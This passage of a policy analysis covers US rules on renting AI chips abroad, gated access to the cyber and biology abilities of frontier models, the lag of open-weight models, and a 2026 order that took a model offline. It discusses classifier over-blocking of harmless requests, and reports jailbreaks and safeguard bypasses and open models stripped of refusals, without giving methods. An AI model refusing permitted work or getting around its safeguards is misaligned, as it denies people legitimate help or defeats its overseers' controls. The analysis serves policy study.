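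There are two good reasons for a low threshold. First, a dangerous specialised model may be small; 758 H100s could train one the size of AlphaFold 2 in four days. Second, a low threshold is harder to evade by splitting an order. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a developer might have hidden a 90-day run of $10^{26}$ operations by dividing 32,500 H100s among four cloud companies. To stay below 12 million TPP at every site, the developer would have to find 43 separate data centres and make them work together.

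These data centres would also have to be technically separate, because the threshold applies to the total across "linked data centers", which BIS defines as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot avoid the rule just by putting half of a customer's chips in another building.

Because TPP measures speed, the threshold is a poor guide to how much computing a customer does in total. A company that rents 10,000 H100s for one day crosses it and completes about $3.4 \times 10^{23}$ operations, while a company that stays under it with 757 H100s can complete almost $10^{25}$ operations every year. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that it is also unclear whether an operator has to add up the access of unrelated customers. If it does, two unrelated Chinese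 companies that rent 400 H100s each from the same data centre would put it over the threshold. A data centre's duties would then depend on how many Chinese customers it has, even if none of them could train a large model.

### From the chip seller to the customer's customer

Suppose a data centre in Japan orders servers from an American company. One of the data centre's customers is a Singapore software company that rents 900 H100s and whose ultimate parent is in Shenzhen. Those chips have an aggregate TPP of 14.2 million, so the sale needs a licence if the server maker has "knowledge" of these facts. In export law, knowledge includes being aware that the facts are highly probable.

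BIS expects the server maker to find out how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers, and to be able to show BIS what it learned. If the data centre refuses to answer or doesn't know, that is a red flag, and BIS will presume that the server maker had knowledge unless it resolves the red flag before going ahead. The server maker therefore has to check the data centre, which in turn checks its own customers. The server maker has strong leverage because a data centre that won't answer questions may not get its next shipment.

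BIS's explanatory preamble to the rule extends the checks to a third layer. Suppose the Singapore company is independent but trains models for a company in Shenzhen, helps to train them, or simply provides a model to it. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, BIS also counts this as computing power for a restricted company. The Japanese operator would have to ask the Singapore company who its customers are, and the law firm warns that existing contracts may not entitle the operator to an answer.

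The same duties apply to chips that are already in place. If the Japanese data centre bought its chips lawfully and takes on a large Chinese customer two years later, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer and the operator needs a licence, even if the chips haven't moved and the operator had no part in importing them. According to WilmerHale, data centres run by American companies abroad get no exception. Jones Day explains that a supplier that sells chips without needing a licence must warn the buyer that a later change of use may require one.

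These checks rely on customers being honest. Besides splitting its work, a renter can hide behind anonymous shell companies or disguise its location with virtual private networks, as Tan points out. The red-flag rule does little against a shell company with convincing papers, because the data centre will believe them and unknowingly give the seller wrong answers.

### The exception, the licences and the deadline

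The rule exempts one kind of use, "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that picks products in an online shop or videos in a social media app. A data centre may provide restricted companies with any amount of computing power if they use it only for these systems, but the supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest things, and it loses the exemption if it also generates content. For example, a model that an online shop uses both to choose products and to write their descriptions would not qualify.

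All other restricted companies above the threshold depend on licences, which BIS will consider case by case. Data centres that already provide a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies must hold a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November. A pending application is not enough. BIS did not define "significant volume", but WilmerHale thinks it probably means the 12 million threshold. A data centre that continues without a licence will "face future export restrictions".

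The US government cannot suspend a customer itself, and the provider that can is often a foreign company. The government can threaten to withhold the next generation of chips from that provider, which is a strong threat if the provider plans to expand but a weaker one if it is content with the chips it has.

BIS also now requires a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are, because it considers these countries likely places for chips to go missing. Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. A Malaysian cloud company has to wait for a licence to buy chips that Amazon or Microsoft can bring into Malaysia without one, so this part of the rule favours the companies that already own most of the world's compute.

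### Headquarters as a stand-in for danger

The rule is precise about quantity and nationality, but neither shows what a customer does with the chips. If a Chinese hospital group rents 800 H100s to train a model to read scans, the rental needs a licence. A company with a German parent could rent the same number in the same data centre to build tools for breaking into networks, and that rental would not need one.

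A practical reason for this is that a cloud provider can check ownership more easily than use. A rule based on use would require inspecting customers' work or trusting their declarations. The recommender exception does rely on declarations, because neither chip-hours nor ownership records show whether a system ranks videos or writes text.

Licensing could offset some of the imprecision. The operator of the hospital group's data centre could explain the project to BIS and get permission, perhaps with conditions. But BIS would have to review many applications quickly and well, and Tan cites findings by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that BIS was already struggling to enforce the rules on hardware. If BIS falls behind, the hospital group may lose its computing power in February because BIS has not reviewed the application.

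The rule also has a large gap in coverage. Chips in an American data centre haven't been exported, and the National Law Review concludes that the rule doesn't reach computing power rented from them. A Chinese company that loses access to chips in Malaysia can try to rent the same model in Virginia. Tan warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to turn to American ones. He thinks they had preferred South-East Asia because the US government has more legal and practical power to gather intelligence at home. If they moved to the United States, that would defeat the purpose of denying China computing power, but the government could observe them and order a provider to cut them off.

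### Whether BIS had the authority

The rule's legal basis is strongest for new shipments. BIS has long been able to attach conditions to chip exports, and Tan wrote in May that it could use them to limit cloud rentals abroad, although it had never done so. The legal basis is more doubtful for chips already installed, because BIS is in effect licensing a service that one foreign company sells to another. WilmerHale says this appears to expand BIS's powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and that it is unclear whether the statute supports every part of the rule.

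BIS's earlier support for the Remote Access Security Act is evidence that existing law does not let it control remote access to chips through the cloud. The bill would give BIS that power, and the bureau apparently supported it because it believed it needed a change in the law. The House of Representatives passed a version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a revised version in 2025, which the House also passed. The bill would change the definition of an export to include remote access, so it would cover data centres inside the United States, which the November rule does not. It would also let BIS impose civil and criminal penalties on cloud companies. The bill had not become law by 18 November 2026, and if the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

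In the preamble, BIS also argues that the 2023 requirement for chips "for an entity" in China always covered some rentals. Under the test quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a licence was necessary if a restricted company was the "exclusive or primary (greater than 50 percent of total compute)" remote user of the data centre. BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

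The two tests can give opposite results. A data centre with 100,000 H100s that rents 40,000 of them to Tencent passes the 50% test, because Tencent uses less than half, but is more than 50 times over the new threshold. A data centre with 100 H100s that serves one Chinese start-up fails the 50% test but is far below the new threshold. Nvidia seems to have had a similar share in mind before the rule came out. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Nvidia told data centre operators in early November that 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies.

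Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments "contestable", and the National Law Review ridicules them. The wording of the 2023 rule allows BIS's reading, since someone can install chips "for" a company that never owns them. But Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) described the rule's purpose as stopping Chinese companies from getting chips through their foreign subsidiaries and branches. The opinions of 2009 and 2014 supported the opposite reading to BIS's, and Tan still called the rentals "perfectly legal" in May 2026. Whatever a court might decide, data centre operators had little reason to suspect that they were breaking the law. If BIS starts to punish them, operators elsewhere will learn that a use of American chips that looks lawful today may count as a violation three years later,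 and some will buy other chips.

### The arguments for leaving rentals open

Supporters of the restriction argue that if a government believes advanced chips would help China's military and intelligence services, it makes little sense to ban their sale but allow their rental. Tan finds that rented computing power is more than enough for training leading models and analysing intelligence, but not for autonomous weapons or split-second battlefield decisions, which need chips on the spot. Supporters also expect the restriction to slow Chinese AI companies that compete with American ones, and to make permission to buy chips more valuable to Beijing in negotiations.

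Tan reports three main reasons for leaving the rentals alone. One is that a Chinese developer who rents from Amazon may reveal something about its progress, because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. This is a good argument for allowing rentals from American companies, but a much weaker one for allowing rentals from Malaysian or Japanese operators outside the law's reach. The November rule fits this argument fairly well because it does not cover data centres inside the United States, though BIS may have lacked the power to include them.

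Another reason is market share. Tan reports forecasts that the South-East Asian data centre market will exceed $30 billion by 2030, and American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. If local operators have to answer questions about every customer's owners to use American chips, they may prefer Chinese ones, and their countries may later adopt Chinese technical standards too. This is a longer-term risk, because Chinese manufacturers currently have very few AI chips to spare for export.

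The last reason is timing. Tan describes cloud controls as a lever that the US government "can pull only once". As long as Chinese companies depend on rented American chips, the government could cut them off in a crisis, when it would hurt most. Cutting them off early would give them years to build or find alternatives. Tan also says that INF Tech's 2,300 rented chips are enough to adapt a leading model but "orders of magnitude" too few to train a new one. "Orders of magnitude" seems overstated. A 90-day run of $10^{26}$ operations takes about 14,300 B200s, which is roughly six times INF Tech's number, and Tencent's 15,000 chips would be enough for it, although the largest models may now need more.

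The argument about timing is persuasive only if Chinese companies would otherwise stay dependent, and Tan's own evidence on this is mixed. Beijing was already pressing its companies to use Chinese chips and was considering limits on imports. If they are leaving anyway, restricting cloud access will have less effect the longer the United States waits. Tan concludes that the United States will eventually have to restrict that access if it keeps trying to deny China the most advanced AI. He would apply strict checks first to companies on the Entity List and to clusters large enough to train frontier models, which is a much higher threshold than the one BIS chose.

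### Undoing the rule

On paper, the US government can loosen or tighten these controls easily. It can grant a licence to one data centre and refuse another, or amend the rule after public comment. It can also write to a single company to say that it needs a licence for a particular shipment or customer, which is much faster than the 180-day wait in the 2024 proposal. The government stopped the AI Diffusion Rule with a press release two days before companies had to comply, but clearing up the legal position took another 18 months.

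The effects on customers will last longer. A Japanese operator that gives up a Chinese customer in February will try to rent the chips to someone else, perhaps for five years, so a licence granted in June may come too late. A Chinese company that has rewritten its software for Huawei's chips has less reason to return. China may also respond with measures that hurt third parties. When the US extended its export controls to Chinese companies' majority-owned subsidiaries in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, and both then suspended their measures for a year.

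Another BIS rule is hard to reconcile with the idea that renting chips out is safer and more reversible than selling them. In January, BIS (2026) began to review licence applications for selling chips such as Nvidia's H200 to customers in China case by case, instead of presuming refusal. The conditions in the Federal Register limit shipments to half of what the manufacturer sells for use in the United States, and require Chinese buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so a Chinese company that wants 758 H200s now needs a case-by-case licence whether the chips stay in a Malaysian data centre or go to its own building in Shenzhen, where nobody can take them back. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* quotes Trump defending sales of chips below the most advanced level as "a good thing, not a bad thing".

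### The first weeks

China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and promised "necessary measures". Malaysia and Singapore were already investigating whether companies had sent chips on to other countries, and Malaysia's trade ministry said it would not let anyone use the country to get around export controls. Malaysia's trade minister had also announced that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Those figures would help in checking whether a data centre holds the chips it bought, but not who rents them. BIS threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and further licence requirements, so a few dishonest operators could bring penalties on all of a country's data centres.

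The rule's first effect on providers is more legal and administrative work. Law firms advised them to find out who ultimately owns their customers, rewrite contracts so that they can demand information about customers' customers, and work out how to measure aggregate TPP across their sites. Morrison Foerster suggested that operators consider separating the computing power they sell to restricted companies from the rest, so that links between data centres don't push them over the threshold. Existing services can continue until 17 February 2027, so it is too early to count how many Chinese customers have lost access or where they have gone.

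## Restricting one capability to approved users, and the open models that catch up

The November rule limits how many chips a Chinese company can rent abroad, largely regardless of what the company does with them. A model provider can set finer limits because its systems handle the text of every request. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each set different access rules for different abilities of the same model. Anyone can use the model to write software or summarise a contract, but only approved organisations can use its full hacking abilities, which they need to test their own defences. The precision of this arrangement depends on how well software can recognise a dangerous request, and its coverage depends on how soon somebody publishes an equally capable model for anyone to download.

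### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of companies that defend networks or run infrastructure. They are the same model and cost the same, but Fable 5 has classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. Mythos 5 works without the cybersecurity restrictions.

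The first users of Mythos 5 were the partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that Anthropic had started in April with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not want to release the preview model to the public until it had better safeguards. Meanwhile, the people who maintain important software could use the preview model to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

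Switching a user to a weaker model does less harm than refusing to answer. A student whose question about cell division sets off the biology classifier still gets a good answer from Opus 4.8. A security tester who pays for Fable 5 because Opus 4.8 can't do the job loses more from the switch.

OpenAI restricted its GPT-6 Astra model in a similar way. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out that the unreleased model had "critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that it did. Under OpenAI's rules, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only the goal. In one expert-led test, Astra found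 unknown flaws in a browser and used them to run commands on the computer running it.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests and added classifiers. It also looks for signs of misuse afterwards. Astra refuses a wider range of security requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as high-risk. At first, only a small group of "alpha testers" could use Astra for advanced security work. OpenAI planned to admit more defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

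### False alarms when real threats are rare

Suppose that one request in 100,000 is harmful, and that a classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. Out of 10 million requests, 100 are harmful and the classifier blocks 99 of them. It also blocks about 100,000 harmless ones, so the number of harmless requests it blocks for each harmful one is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 9{,}999{,}900}{0.99 \times 100} \approx 1{,}010$$

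A classifier that correctly identifies 99% of harmful requests and 99% of harmless ones can therefore still be wrong about nearly every request it blocks. To block only one harmless request for each harmful one, it would have to block no more than about one in 100,000 harmless requests.

These numbers are only an illustration, but the little data Anthropic has published suggests the same conclusion. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. If the true figure was 4%, and as many as one session in 1,000 was harmful, then at least 39 of every 40 sessions switched to Opus 4.8 came from people who meant no harm.

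An average error rate also doesn't show which users are wrongly blocked. If 2% of all harmless requests are about biology, and a classifier blocks half of those and no other harmless requests, it wrongly blocks only 1% overall, but biologists will find the model hardly usable. A small test on the website seconds0 found a similar pattern soon after Fable 5's launch. The tester gave the model 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test, 15 in each of eight subjects. The classifier blocked none of the 45 questions in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, but 43 of the other 75, including 11 of the 15 on virology and all 15 on high-school biology. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. Nobody has reviewed this test, and it has too few questions to give a reliable error rate, but the blocks are too concentrated in a few subjects to be chance.

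A provider can wrongly act against fewer users by waiting until a user has been flagged several times. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests at random, only about one harmless user in 1,000 would be flagged three or more times in 20 requests. But these mistakes aren't random. Someone whose job is to test networks by attacking them with the owner's permission may send 20 requests in a row that look like an attack. Waiting for several flags therefore protects casual users much better than it protects professionals.

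### Why Anthropic blocks requests it thinks are harmless

Any classifier needs a cutoff somewhere between clearly safe and clearly dangerous requests. Anthropic deliberately sets the cutoff cautiously, so the classifier also blocks requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this buffer a "safety margin" and says it was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

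Setting the boundary well short of the dangerous requests is meant to catch harmful requests that look nearly innocent. It is also meant to limit the damage from jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that get around a model's safeguards. Many jailbreaks work only for one narrow kind of request, so with this margin a minor jailbreak gets the user an answer that was harmless anyway.

As the margin widens, the classifier blocks more and more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stops. Suppose Anthropic widens the margin until the classifier in the illustration catches 99.9% of harmful requests instead of 99%, and that this increases the share of harmless requests it blocks from 1% to 5%. Out of 10 million requests, the classifier would stop about one more harmful request and 400,000 more harmless ones. That is worthwhile only if a single harmful answer could do enormous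 damage.

Anthropic makes this argument for biology in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it believed the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. This let staff refine the classifier while people used the model for other things, instead of delaying the launch by weeks or months. They rewrote the rules on allowed and forbidden subjects, retrained the classifier, and announced in August that it now triggered about 85% fewer switches to a weaker model on biology questions. People could now ask Fable 5 about their lab results, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

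In September Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced a similar relaxation for cybersecurity. The updated model, Fable 5.1, may look for flaws in software but not develop exploits (code or methods that use a flaw to attack). It still hands over penetration testing (authorised attacks that test a system's defences) to a weaker model. Programmers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, can expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session than with Fable 5's earlier safeguards. The company also describes this as 60% fewer false positives, but that overstates how much better the classifier became at recognising harmless requests, because part of the improvement came from allowing a task that Anthropic used to block.

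These changes are evidence that a provider can loosen a restriction within two or three months without changing the model. It can tighten one as quickly. For example, after a government order in June, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks one reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases but also blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests than before.

A provider can make a restriction more precise by keeping it secret. Anthropic did this with a safeguard that affected some machine-learning work, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash*. The company explained that a hidden safeguard is harder to evade, so it can be narrower. After protests, it made the safeguard visible and said this would lead to more false positives. Making it visible was the right choice, because people who don't know they've been restricted can't complain, and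 a mistake could last indefinitely.

There is less evidence about the attacks that get through. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole range of harmful behaviour, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. But Anthropic also reported that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards one in a short initial test.

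In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried eight times would succeed at least once about half the time. The 91.5% figure appears to cover only the refusals OpenAI trained into the model, and the classifiers and account checks should stop many of the attempts that get past them. All of these figures come from the companies that sell the models.

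### Approving the user instead of the request

When two people send identical requests, no classifier can tell them apart, so the provider needs to know who is asking. A bank's security analyst and an intruder may ask exactly the same question about the same code. The same problem arises in biology, where scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and where research on the toxic parts of snake venom led to the blood-pressure drug captopril.

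This helps because a classifier raises fewer false alarms for each harmful request it blocks when harmful requests are more common. If a provider can identify a group of risky accounts in which one request in 100 is harmful, a classifier that used to block 1,000 harmless requests for each harmful one will block only one harmless request for each harmful one in that group. In a carefully checked group of hospital security teams, harmful requests may be so rare that the provider would do better to switch the classifier off for them.

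Anthropic is building two programmes that work this way. Its Cyber Verification Program gives security professionals less restricted versions of its weaker models, and will later include Mythos-class models. For approved scientists, the Life Sciences Verification Program lifts only the restrictions on biology research. Approval in one field doesn't lift the restrictions in the other, so a vaccine researcher doesn't get help with hacking. This is more precise than licensing the whole model.

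The programmes are less precise about which users they admit. At release, Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of Fable 5.1, was available only to a set of US organisations. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to admit more, including foreign ones. A hospital in Portugal needs to find flaws in its network as much as one in Ohio does, so the restriction used nationality as a proxy for danger, as the November rule on chips does.

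The companies also have a commercial interest in whom they approve. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI sees sales for defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, but only a handful of partners were to get Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. The revenue gives OpenAI a reason to admit more lawful users, though large companies are more attractive customers than small charities or town councils. OpenAI also promised $10 million in free use of its models, especially for security teams without round-the-clock staff. VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* names four of the first recipients: Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits. All four specialise in security, and their work may protect many other organisations, but it does not give a small hospital access to the model.

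A provider can also sell the results of a restricted capability without giving customers direct access to it. Anthropic's Claude Security product uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code and suggest repairs, which a person then reviews. The customer gets the repairs but can't ask the model to attack someone else's network. For many organisations without security experts, this is probably more useful than direct access.

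### How far behind the open models are

These restrictions work only on models that a provider keeps on its own computers. When a developer publishes an open-weight model, anyone can copy the weights, run them privately and train the model to stop refusing requests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor users, repair safeguards or withdraw the model.

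On 13 June, four days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the Chinese company Zhipu AI, or Z.ai, released an open-weight model called GLM-5.2. In July AISI published a comparison of GLM-5.2 with closed models, whose weights are private. One set of tests had 70 short hacking tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months before GLM-5.2. The other tests were longer attacks on simulated networks. One had 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimated that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in that test as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

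AISI concluded that the best open models were four to seven months behind on hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It regards the network tests as weaker evidence because it ran fewer of them and the simulated networks had no staff trying to stop the intruder. AISI may have slightly underestimated the open models, because it did little to get the best performance out of them. The open models were also cheaper. A long attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model.

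In May Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the lag in general ability had averaged four months since January, based on an index that combines many tests. The newest estimate for hacking, in the October entries of Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, puts GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, six to seven months behind. Because AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, this doesn't show that the gap widened again after July.

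The true gap may be larger than public tests suggest, because developers can prepare their models for tests they know. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public and private tests and found that the gap was almost twice as large on the private ones. If Epoch AI's May estimate was too low by the same factor, open models were nearly eight months behind in general ability. AISI's estimate is probably less affected, because AISI used its own hacking tasks.

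The lag also depends on the kind of hacking. SecureWorld's *Alert* puts GLM-5.2 in roughly the same range as Claude Mythos at finding software flaws, at least in targeted tests. Z.ai's own results for GLM-5.3, reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), put it ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known flaws but behind both at exploiting flaws. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking overall than the strongest closed US models, though probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it was released.

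AISI and CAISI jointly tested a third Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, and again found a large gap in exploit development. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading US models, and that it helped with attacks without refusing. The article suggests that distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, might explain the gap. A distilled model can't learn from answers that a classifier held back, so it is plausible that Anthropic's restrictions also slow down imitators in the restricted skills, but nobody has shown that this happened.

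Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant who had seen hackers on Russian-language forums discuss how easily they could get around the safeguards of the open model GLM-5.2. In August researchers found that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government. These reports show that some of the use Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to restrict happens outside their control, but not how much, so nobody can yet say what share of it their restrictions cover.

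Z.ai initially gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners and held back the weights during two weeks of safety evaluation, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Even a short delay gives defenders some warning, but once the weights are public, Z.ai has no more control over the model than anyone else. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking abilities of certain closed models, but it reportedly does not cover open ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

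### Running an open model on eight chips

If nobody can withdraw an open model, a government might still try to control the computers that run it, but running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory if each parameter is an 8-bit number, which takes up one byte. A single server can hold eight Nvidia H200 chips with 141 gigabytes each, or 1,128 in total, which leaves about 128 gigabytes for the text the model is working on.

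At 15,832 TPP per chip, the server's aggregate TPP is

$$8 \times 15{,}832 = 126{,}656$$

or about 1% of the 12 million at which the November rule starts to apply. A company could run 94 such servers in one data centre and remain below the threshold.

Real open models need even less memory. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, which cites Z.ai's announcement, GLM-5.3 uses the same base model, so it should need about as much memory. Z.ai has also published a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, with 320 billion parameters.

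| Model | Memory for the parameters at 8 bits | H200 chips needed | Share of 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 320 GB | 3 | 0.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 GB | 6 | 0.8% |
| A model with a trillion parameters | 1,000 GB | 8 | 1.1% |

At $2 per chip-hour, eight chips cost $384 a day. A criminal group could pay that, and the November rule would not apply to the group unless it belonged to a company from one of the restricted countries. Egan and Heim's customer checks would not identify the group either, because running the server for a year at 40% utilisation takes only about a thousandth of $10^{26}$ operations. A threshold low enough to cover single servers would also cover very many ordinary businesses and universities, and would still miss anyone who owned the server. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the performance of the best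 models within a year.

### What defenders do with a few months

The argument for gated access is that it gives defenders time to prepare. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had early access to Mythos Preview. It fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with about 30 a month over the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also describes a sharp rise in published software flaws after the release of Claude Mythos. The number of fixes is an imperfect measure of safety, because attackers would never have found or used many of these bugs. Still, Mozilla fixed about fourteen times its usual monthly number, and did so before a comparable open model existed.

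A patch doesn't protect anyone who hasn't installed it, and once published it may help attackers find the flaw. In June Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches and full attacks from 8 of 21 patches to the core of Windows. In late October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, had built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, from patches that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The tests were different, but an open model was doing this kind of work some four months after Anthropic had reported it in a restricted model.

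The months of preparation are therefore worth most to organisations that can both find flaws and deliver repairs quickly. A browser can update itself within days, but a hospital may have to keep using old equipment that it can't easily replace or update. The security blogger jyn argued in September that Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak were running out of time now that anyone could download GLM-5.3 Flash. Jyn considered getting repairs installed the hardest remaining task.

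The opposite view is that gated access mainly burdens people who obey the law. Criminals can download GLM-5.3, while a security tester without approval gets a weaker model or none. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems during a test. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article found this overstated because a gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can.

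Restrictions may also drive lawful users to open models. An open model lets a company keep its data private and adapt the model to its work, and no provider can change or withdraw it later. But when a security team switches for these reasons, a provider can no longer observe how the team uses the model, and will not notice if one of its members misuses it.

This criticism is largely right about finding flaws. Open models are already close to the best closed ones at it, so restricting it hinders defenders a lot while doing little to stop attackers. Anthropic made a similar distinction in September when it let Fable 5.1 search for flaws. The case for restricting exploit building is better, because closed models still have a clear lead and a good exploit turns a flaw into an attack. OpenAI has an even stronger reason to restrict Astra, since no published test shows an open model near its level.

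It is uncertain how long the lead will last. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in hacking ability. If open models stay six to seven months behind the best closed models and reproduce such jumps, they would reach that level in October or November 2026. If they follow the older trend instead, they would reach it around May or June 2027. AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its results which would happen.

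A restriction on Mythos-level hacking may therefore have already lost much of its purpose, or it may still be useful for another six months. The 2024 proposal on cloud customers would have ended a ban after 365 days unless the Commerce Secretary justified keeping it. Anthropic and OpenAI could similarly set a date, well under a year away, to test the best open models and lift any restriction on abilities those models already have.

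## The June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

Anthropic chose Fable 5's launch restrictions itself and could loosen them when it was ready. Three days after the launch, the US government imposed a much broader restriction, and every customer lost access to the model for 18 days. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model. The case is a good test of reversibility because the conditions were favourable. The weights had stayed on computers controlled by Anthropic or its hosting providers, and both sides said they wanted a quick solution.

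### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times beforehand and that the government had not objected.

Within two days, researchers at Amazon found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

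Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that someone from the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without describing it. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5:21 p.m. Under its main requirement, quoted in a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), Anthropic needed a licence until further notice to export either model to any country or provide it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

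Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS require a single company to get a licence. BIS can send such a letter privately and without consulting the public, and the letter can take effect at once. Anthropic carried out this order in less than five hours.

The models came back in stages.

| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A small group of network defenders |
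| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | US organisations that the government approved |
| 30 June (controls lifted) | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| 1 July | The public | Approved US organisations |

Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's website, apps and API on 1 July, and Anthropic promised to restore it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as quickly as possible. Amazon Bedrock seems to have had it back almost immediately, since Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), also dated 1 July, describes a successful test. *Fable's Return and Fallout* dates the return on all three clouds only as "soon after" 1 July.

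### An order about foreigners that cut off Americans

In export law, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Giving such a person controlled technology inside the United States counts as an export to their home country, called a "deemed export". The order therefore covered a Canadian engineer working in Seattle and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It still allowed Americans to use the models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic says it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

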